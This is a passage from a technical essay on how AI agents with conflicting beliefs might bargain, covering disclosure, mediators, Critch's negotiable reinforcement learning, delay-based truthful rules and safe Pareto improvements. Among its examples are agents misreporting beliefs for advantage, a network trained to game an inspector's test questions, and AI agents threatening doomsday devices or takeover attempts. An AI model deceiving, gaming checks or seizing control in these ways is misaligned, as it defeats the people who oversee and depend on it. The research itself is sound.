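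This chain of inferences fails if A is not sure that B took the test. Suppose half of all agents have no score, the rest are equally likely to have any score, and the two groups are equally strong on average. In equilibrium, B will disclose a score of 5 or more and hide a score of 4 or less. A silent agent might be weak or might be untested, and A's best estimate of its strength is about 4.6. Developers could prevent much of this problem by agreeing that every agent takes the same tests, so that A can infer that a silent agent is hiding its score.

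A test result is easier to certify than a prior. An inspector could run B's network on an agreed list of questions and certify the answers, but B's developer could have trained it to give favourable answers to such questions. Disclosure can also weaken B's bargaining position, because if A learns exactly which offers B would accept, A can offer the lowest of them.

Agents could also check reports against shared data, refusing a report that fits the records badly rather than one that is far from their own model. In the record of 20 refused threats, 6 were executed, so a credence of 0.3 fits best. If agents refuse any report that makes this record less than one-twentieth as likely as 0.3 does, they will accept reports between about 0.10 and 0.57. With ten times as many records in the same proportion, the range shrinks to between about 0.22 and 0.38. An honest agent with an unusual prior might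 still have its report refused, but only when the evidence is against it. This test is less useful for events with few precedents, and a conflict between advanced AI agents might have none.

### A common language for games

Agents need a shared format before they can compare models. One such format is the Game Description Language, which researchers at Stanford designed for programs that play unfamiliar games. It uses logical rules to state who the players are, how the game starts, which moves are legal, how each move changes the situation and what each player receives at the end. A later extension adds chance and hidden information.

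Two agents that exchanged such descriptions could find differences they would otherwise miss. In the earlier example, A offers B 20 units without knowing that B has another partner. B's description would include a move that A's lacked, and A could then ask for evidence that the other partner exists.

The agents would still have to decide how to combine descriptions that contain different moves. They couldn't just average the payoffs, because A's model contains no payoff for a move A has never considered. Sasaki and Kijima's method fills the gap with a payoff of minus infinity, but the average of 30 and minus infinity is minus infinity, so the combined game would imply that B could never benefit from a deal it already has. A better rule would be to include any move that either agent can show to be possible, and to use the payoff estimate of whichever agent has evidence about it.

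Agents that use a common format can still mean different things by the same terms. Two agents might both include a move called "attack" but disagree about whether a cyber intrusion counts as one. They would have to agree on such definitions too, and since a definition can favour one side, they may bargain over it just as they bargain over the resource.

### Estimating a game by simulation

Many disputes are too complicated for anyone to write down every move and payoff, but a simulator may still show what would happen if the agents followed particular strategies. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) use methods that turn such simulations into a smaller game, called an empirical game. An analyst starts with a few strategies for each player, simulates combinations of them and records the average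 payoffs. The analyst then solves this small game, uses the solution to search for strategies worth adding, and repeats the process.

Their main contribution is an algorithm for finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is a stricter solution concept than Nash equilibrium. It also specifies what each player believes at every point where it might have to act, and each player's strategy must be the best one given those beliefs, even at points that play is not expected to reach. This is useful in bargaining because some Nash equilibria depend on a threat that the player making it would not want to carry out.

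Konicki and colleagues prove that the algorithm works only for two-player zero-sum games, and bargaining is not zero-sum, since both sides lose from conflict. For two classes of games that are not zero-sum, they tested the algorithm experimentally, and it found good approximations in a reasonable time. They also found that, when the underlying game had complex hidden information, using this solution concept instead of an ordinary Nash equilibrium to decide which strategies to explore gave better empirical games.

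Konicki and colleagues do not study agents with conflicting private models. To use their methods for building a common model, the agents would have to agree on the simulator, the initial strategies and the solution concept. They should also share their simulation results. Suppose agents A and B use the same simulator to estimate A's chance of winning a conflict over 100 units, and each runs it 1,000 times. If the true chance is 50 per cent, their estimates will typically differ by about 2 percentage points. When A's estimate is higher, which should happen about half the time, their demands under the Nash solution will exceed the pot. They can avoid this by pooling the 2,000 runs and using a single estimate.

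A simulator could make it harder to lie about the game, because each agent could rerun the other's simulations. But the principals might then argue about how to build the simulator, since a small change in an assumption could shift the result by several units.

### Mediators

A mediator could run the whole procedure. Each agent would report its private model to the mediator in confidence. The mediator would check the reports, combine them and tell each agent only what to do. If the reports were too far apart, it could announce a refusal without revealing either model, so an agent would risk less by reporting honestly when no deal followed. In noisy Chicken, the mediator could also toss a coin to choose between the two equilibria, so neither agent could gain by exaggerating the disputed payoff.

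The coin toss works because the two equilibria have nearly the same total payoff. If being aggressive were worth 50 to A and 10 to B, a coin toss would often choose the much worse equilibrium, and a mediator that used the agents' reports to avoid this would again give them a reason to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers mediated procedures too, so in settings like theirs no mediator can secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy.

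A mediator with more authority could also act for the agents. Each agent would hand over control only if the other did too, and would otherwise keep its default policy. This would prevent an agent from agreeing to a shared model and then ignoring the result, much as a Target might ignore the data-fit rule. Principals would have to trust the mediator with their agents' secrets and actions. Rival companies might accept a regulator or a jointly audited program in this role, but rival states would probably find it harder to agree on a mediator.

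### State of the work in 2026

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an implementation of the full procedure. Clifton calculated the results of simple reporting rules in a game with two actions for each agent. The experiment did not involve extracting a model from a neural network, training an agent to report one, or combining models with different moves. In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that researchers did not yet understand the procedure well enough to say with confidence how promising it was. Simulation-based game models and formal game languages exist as separate tools, but their developers built them to analyse or play games, not to settle disagreements between agents that might benefit from lying about the game.

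## Agreements that do not need a shared model

Agents can sometimes settle while they still disagree. Take the two agents that each believe they have an 85 per cent chance of winning a conflict over 100 units. Conflict would cost each agent 25 units, so each expects 60 from it, and no fixed split can satisfy both. Suppose they can instead stage a harmless contest, such as a simulated conflict, and each is also 85 per cent sure of winning that. They agree that the winner gets 65 units and the loser 35. Each then expects 0.85 × 65 + 0.15 × 35 = 60.5 units, so both prefer the contest to conflict, although neither has changed its mind about who is stronger.

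The agents don't have to think that the contest accurately tests strength, but each must expect to do at least as well from it as from conflict. If the winner takes the whole pot, an agent must therefore put its chance of winning at 60 per cent or more.

### Trading on different beliefs

*Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yildiz, 2002) shows how much such bets can achieve. Two risk-averse agents each own an asset that will pay out once, on a fixed date. They have no private information but may disagree about the payouts. Public news arrives before the date. The agents bargain through a series of offers, each of which expires unless accepted immediately. An offer can divide the total payout differently for each possible course of the news.

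Waiting does not shrink the payouts, but it takes away chances to bet and insure. Once the news is out, an agent that would have lost a bet will no longer accept it, and nobody will insure a loss that has already happened. Yildiz proves that if the agents can write every Pareto optimal contract, there is an equilibrium in which they accept the first offer, and all other equilibria give them the same expected payoffs. A contract is Pareto optimal if no other would make one agent better off without making the other worse off, judged by each agent's own beliefs. Under some further conditions, immediate agreement is the only outcome. The agents need only be able to share risks and make side bets on the events they disagree about.

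In one of his examples, two agents delay agreement unless they can make a side bet. Agent 1 is sure that the news will favour asset 1, and agent 2 is sure that it will favour asset 2. The favoured asset will pay 16, and the other will pay 9 or 0 with equal odds. Each agent's utility is the square root of what it receives. If the agents can only sell shares in the assets, agent 1 expects a utility of 4 from waiting and agent 2 expects about 4.24. No sale today gives both of them that much, so they wait. With a side bet, they can agree today that whoever is right about the news will get both payouts. Each is sure of winning and expects a utility of 4.5, so they sign at once.

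Yildiz concludes that the earlier models in which optimism delays agreement, including his own, rest on an unstated assumption that the parties cannot make side bets. Side bets can lead to an early deal in a different way from his immediate agreement theorem, which relies on the players expecting their disagreement to last.

### A jointly owned system

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies two parties that build one AI system to act for both of them. They might be companies or states that would otherwise build rival systems. They have different goals and beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. Together they must choose a policy, which fixes what the system will do after every possible series of observations. Critch looks for policies that are Pareto optimal when each party judges them by its own beliefs.

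An obvious proposal is to give each owner's goals a fixed weight and have the system maximise the weighted sum. Critch proves that this is not generally Pareto optimal when the owners' beliefs differ. After a series of observations *o*, a Pareto optimal policy must instead choose the action that maximises

*w*₁*P*₁(*o*)E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)E₂[*U*₂]

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights, *P*₁(*o*) is the probability that owner 1's beliefs assigned to those observations, and E₁[*U*₁] is how well owner 1 now expects the action to serve its goals. The terms for owner 2 are defined the same way. Influence therefore shifts towards the owner whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

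Suppose the owners start with equal weights of 0.5, and owner 1 gives an event a probability of 0.9 while owner 2 gives it 0.1. If the event happens, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it does not happen, the ratio is 1 to 9.

Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. With fixed, equal weights, the robot always halves the cake, and each gets 20. With shifting weights, it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it.

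To prove the theorem, Critch imagines a coin toss that nobody sees. On heads, the world works as Alice believes and only her goals count, and on tails the same is true of Bob. A policy is Pareto optimal for the two owners exactly when it is the best policy for this world, with *w*₁ as the chance of heads. The robot's observations are evidence about the coin, so the weights change according to Bayes' rule. If the owners have the same beliefs, the observations carry no information about the coin and the weights stay fixed.

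The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Even a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, so the owners still have to bargain over the weights. Critch notes that his result does not account for what each owner could get without an agreement.

### Where bets fail

A bet needs an event that both sides can observe, and if they avoid a conflict, they may never learn who was right. In the $100,000 lawsuit, the plaintiff thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning and the defendant put this at 40 per cent. They cannot settle by betting on the verdict, because they would have to pay for a trial to get one. But they could bet on a related event, such as another court's upcoming ruling on the same question in someone else's case. Suppose each side's forecast for that ruling is the same as for its own case. If the defendant agrees to pay $100,000 should the other plaintiff win,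 this plaintiff expects $70,000 instead of the $60,000 it would net at trial, and the defendant expects to pay $40,000 instead of $50,000. Many disputes, such as whether a threat was a bluff, have no parallel case to bet on.

The loser also has to keep to the agreement. Small differences in belief can shift a lot of influence in Critch's scheme, because the weights multiply with each observation. Suppose Alice gives each of 100 independent events a 60 per cent chance, Bob gives each 40 per cent, and 60 of them happen. Alice's weight is then more than 3,000 times Bob's. Bob would have accepted this risk when the system was new, but he now has a strong reason to sabotage it or build another.

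Critch assumes that the owners know each other's real beliefs and lists misreporting as an unsolved problem. In the cake example, Bob can gain by misreporting. Suppose he secretly agrees with Alice that the cake will probably look red. If he admits it, the weights never move and each gets 20. If he claims to think the colours equally likely, a red cake shifts the weights to 0.45 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob, and the robot still halves it. A green cake shifts them to 0.05 and 0.25, and Bob gets it all. He now expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21, while Alice's average falls to 18.

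Even honest owners can agree on a bet for bad reasons. Alice does better from the all-or-nothing policy than from half a cake only if red has a chance above two-thirds, and Bob only if it has a chance below one-third, so no single forecast justifies both choices. If the colours are in fact equally likely, each gets 15 on average instead of 20, a loss of a quarter.

This objection is weaker when the bet replaces a conflict. If the agents that bet 65 units against 35 are in fact equally strong, each gets 50 on average from the bet, compared with 25 from fighting. They rejected an even split because they made opposite errors, but the bet still saves the 50 units that fighting would have destroyed.

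### Rules that reward honesty whatever one's prior

Agents can also use a bargaining rule under which their beliefs about each other do not matter. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2023) proposes one for a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation. Suppose valuations run from 0 to 100. Both sides report theirs, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint after a delay that reduces the value of the deal. The percentage of the value left when they trade equals the reported surplus, which is the difference between the two reports. If the surplus is 60, they wait until 60 per cent of the value is left, and only a surplus of 100 lets them trade immediately.

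Suppose the good costs the seller 20 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If both report honestly, the price is 50 and each side's gain is 30, but only 60 per cent of the value survives the wait, which reduces each gain to 18. If the buyer claims to value the good at only 60, the price falls to 40, but only 40 per cent of the value survives, so the buyer gains 0.4 × 40 = 16. If it claims 100, the wait is shorter and 80 per cent survives, but the price rises to 60, so the buyer gains 0.8 × 20 = 16. Reporting honestly is the buyer's best choice whatever the seller reports, so the buyer does not need a prior about the seller.

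The agents could get the same average result without waiting. A machine draws a price between 0 and 100, with all prices equally likely, and they trade only if both accept it. Both accept prices between 20 and 80, which come up in 60 per cent of draws and average 50, so each side again gains 18 on average. Neither agent can gain by refusing a price it would be willing to pay or receive.

Some loss is unavoidable under rules like these, as we would expect from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show that with two parties the loss never exceeds a quarter of the largest possible surplus, but smaller surpluses lose a larger share of their value. If the largest possible surplus is 100, a surplus of 50 loses half its value and a surplus of 10 loses nine-tenths. The maximum loss rises to about 38 per cent of the largest possible surplus with three parties and about 47 per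 cent with four.

The rule can perform badly when the alternative to a deal is conflict. For example, the agents that each demanded 65 of the 100 units expected only 40 each from conflict. If a machine draws A's share at random, both will accept only a share between 40 and 60, so they will fight 80 per cent of the time. If they know that conflict is worth at least 25 to each, they can limit the draw to shares between 25 and 75, but they will still fight 60 per cent of the time. A fixed proposal to split the units evenly would always succeed here, and the agents would have no reason to lie about whether they accept it. But they would first have to agree on which split to propose, and a bad choice could rule out deals that both would have liked.

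The agents must also stick to the rule. After a failed draw or during a long wait, both may know that a better deal exists. If they expect to make that deal, they no longer have reason to be honest. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show that a sequence of alternating offers can produce the same result without a binding commitment, whatever the players' priors. In that equilibrium, a player who tries to jump ahead loses the entire surplus to the next proposer. But this works only if all players expect the same punishment, so they must still coordinate on the equilibrium.

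Finally, each agent's valuation must not depend on what the other knows. An agent meets this condition if it holds firmly to its own forecast, but not if it would revise its estimated chance of winning after seeing what the other accepts.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Some proposals leave the agents' demands alone and change what happens when those demands clash. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda, two AI agents negotiate over the values of a successor system. Agent A demands a 50 per cent share, while agent B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They can keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, both will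 attempt a takeover without a doomsday device. Both prefer this to doomsday, even if they disagree completely about who would win.

The same idea can make a threat harmless even when it is carried out. In the threat game, a Target with a credence of 0.05 refuses a Threatener that expected it to give in, and loses 100 units. Suppose the Target's principal had given it a surrogate goal, an extra aim that the principal does not care about, such as preventing the deletion of a worthless file. The Target responds to threats against the file exactly as it would to threats against its principal's real interests. If the Threatener loses 19 units by deleting the file, instead of the 20 it would lose by carrying out the original threat, it will threaten the file. The Target still refuses and the Threatener still carries out its threat, but the principal loses nothing of value.

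The Threatener must believe that the Target would give in just as often to protect the file. The agents therefore need to agree about the Target's policy, but they can still disagree about whether the Threatener is bluffing.

### How renegotiation programs work

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) constructs safe Pareto improvements using computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants must choose the same time slot for a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first principal 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. Each principal thinks the other's program will probably give way to a firm demand, so each submits a program that always insists on its own principal's favourite slot. Each choice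 is the best one given that principal's beliefs, but the programs choose different slots and both principals get 0.

A renegotiation program adds a second stage to such a default program:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. If the other program can renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up its replacement for that outcome, which must be at least as good for both sides.
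4. If the other program has the same replacement, both carry it out. Otherwise, both follow their defaults.

If both programs replace a clash with slot 3, each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

However, the principals might insist on different replacements, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, the agents use a rule chosen beforehand to pick an outcome from the overlap. A principal that dislikes the rule can change its own set instead and get the same result, so choosing the rule does not create another bargaining problem.

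They then prove that, under certain assumptions, each principal is willing to include enough replacements to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. A side's minimum is the least it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting game, this is 1 for each principal. Principal 1 can safely offer slot 3 as a fallback because principal 2 gets no more from it than from giving in and meeting at slot 1, and so has no reason to bargain harder to reach it. A program's set can also depend on the other program, so principal 1 can limit its offer of slot 3 to cases where it would otherwise have done no better.

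The value of this guarantee depends on how bad conflict is. In the 100-unit pot, the worst efficient outcome for an agent is giving up everything and getting 0. A guarantee of 0 adds nothing if conflict leaves each agent with 30 units, but it saves each agent 100 units if conflict leaves them both with −100. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore present the result in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* as protection against outcomes that are worse for everyone than any efficient deal, such as mutual annihilation. For some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions, the agents do no better than this minimum.

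### What the guarantee assumes

The proof allows the principals to have badly mistaken beliefs about each other's programs, but it assumes each is certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate, for example by making a higher demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends this assumption by saying that A would offer the fallback only if B did not bargain harder, so B would lose the fallback by doing so. But it admits that the published version of the program makes the offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional looks like an easy fix, though the Center has not yet confirmed this formally. An agent might also react to a crude fact about the other, such as whether it renegotiates at all, instead of reading the details of its program.

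The result also requires that each agent can read the other's program, verify what it would have done in other circumstances, and be sure that both programs will run as written. The principals must commit independently of each other. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the core argument holds without this last condition, but it has not checked this precisely.

### What the agents must still agree on

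Clifton wrote in 2021 that techniques of this kind seem to need an explicit shared model, which collaborative game specification might provide. The Center's 2026 agenda emphasises that safe Pareto improvements do not require agents to agree on what is fair. Both claims can be true, because agents can agree on what would happen in a conflict without agreeing on how to divide the gains from avoiding it.

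The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues assumes a shared model of the payoffs, meaning that each principal knows what every outcome is worth to both sides. Without that knowledge, the fallback can fail. If principal 1 wrongly thinks that principal 2 would rather skip the meeting than use slot 3, it has no reason to offer slot 3, and both get 0. Macé and colleagues expect that agents could handle private information with programs that disclose it conditionally, but such programs would not help agents that disagree about facts neither can prove.

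The idea seems to require weaker assumptions than the proof. In the doomsday example, the agents only have to recognise when talks have failed, name the same replacement, and each prefer it by its own estimates. They do not need to agree on the odds of a takeover or on how much better the replacement is.

Whether agents must agree on the odds of winning a war depends on what replaces the war. A common example is a lottery that gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won. Macé and colleagues state that this probability must be common knowledge, and note that the plan fails if one side wants those odds while the other insists on 50–50. If two agents each expect 60 of 100 units from war, no lottery works, because its known odds can't give both an expected 60. A simulated war can work, because each agent expects to win it. They still have to agree on a simulator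 and accept its result, but they can disagree about what that result will be.

### Agreements that outsiders can check

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements that do not require either side to read the other's program. In their example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim it by announcement or by sending its navy. Each expects to win the dispute and get a payoff of 5. No agreement on a single outcome or a lottery over outcomes can give both more than 3.5.

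Instead, they agree to write "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, reveal their choices together, and then act in a way that produces the payoffs in the last column:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One navy, one announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every result is at least as good for both countries as the original. Anyone can check afterwards whether they did what they agreed to do. But when both write "navy", a coin toss decides between shared control and a real naval war, so they still fight half the time.

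The new payoffs are the old ones multiplied by 0.6, plus 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players treat two games alike if the payoffs differ only by such a scaling and shift. A change that keeps the structure of one country's payoff table may distort the other's, so the countries must agree on one table.

The method also has no solution for many simple disputes. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each can demand 60 or settle for 40. Splits of 60–40 and 40–60 are both efficient, so the agreement has to leave both unchanged. The method can only multiply each agent's payoffs by one constant and add another, and the only way to do that without changing either split is to leave every payoff as it was. It therefore cannot reduce the harm when both agents demand 60. A renegotiation program can improve that outcome without changing the others, but only if the agents can credibly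 show what they would have done by default.

### How cheaper conflict changes demands

These methods make disagreement less harmful but do not remove it. A and B still make incompatible demands, and they may demand more because conflict would harm them less.

The two agents in the earlier example each saw an 80 per cent chance of the other demanding 40 units and a 20 per cent chance of it demanding 50. When conflict left each with 30 units, both demanded 60 and they fought. If conflict leaves each with −100 instead, demanding 60 brings only 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28 on average, so both demand 50 and share the pot equally. If they then agree to replace conflict with a simulation that leaves each with 30, both will demand 60 again, and each will end up with 30 units instead of 50. The agreement is "safe" only if their original demands stay the same. A simulation that left each with 0 would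 have avoided the problem, since demanding 60 would then bring only 48 on average.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions that could prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the agreement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join. An agent that now demands 60 from everyone satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have demanded 50 without the prospect of a less damaging conflict. If it then meets a counterpart that demands 50 and has not joined, they actually fight and each gets −100. The Center has not settled whether agents need to meet the second, stricter condition.

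The order of commitments may matter too. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before it sets its demands has something to lose from threats against that goal, so it has less reason to demand more. If it sets its demands first, it may do so knowing that the threats will be harmless. The Center also warns that developers could block surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system from changing its values without human approval. A war could then leave nobody able to approve the change.
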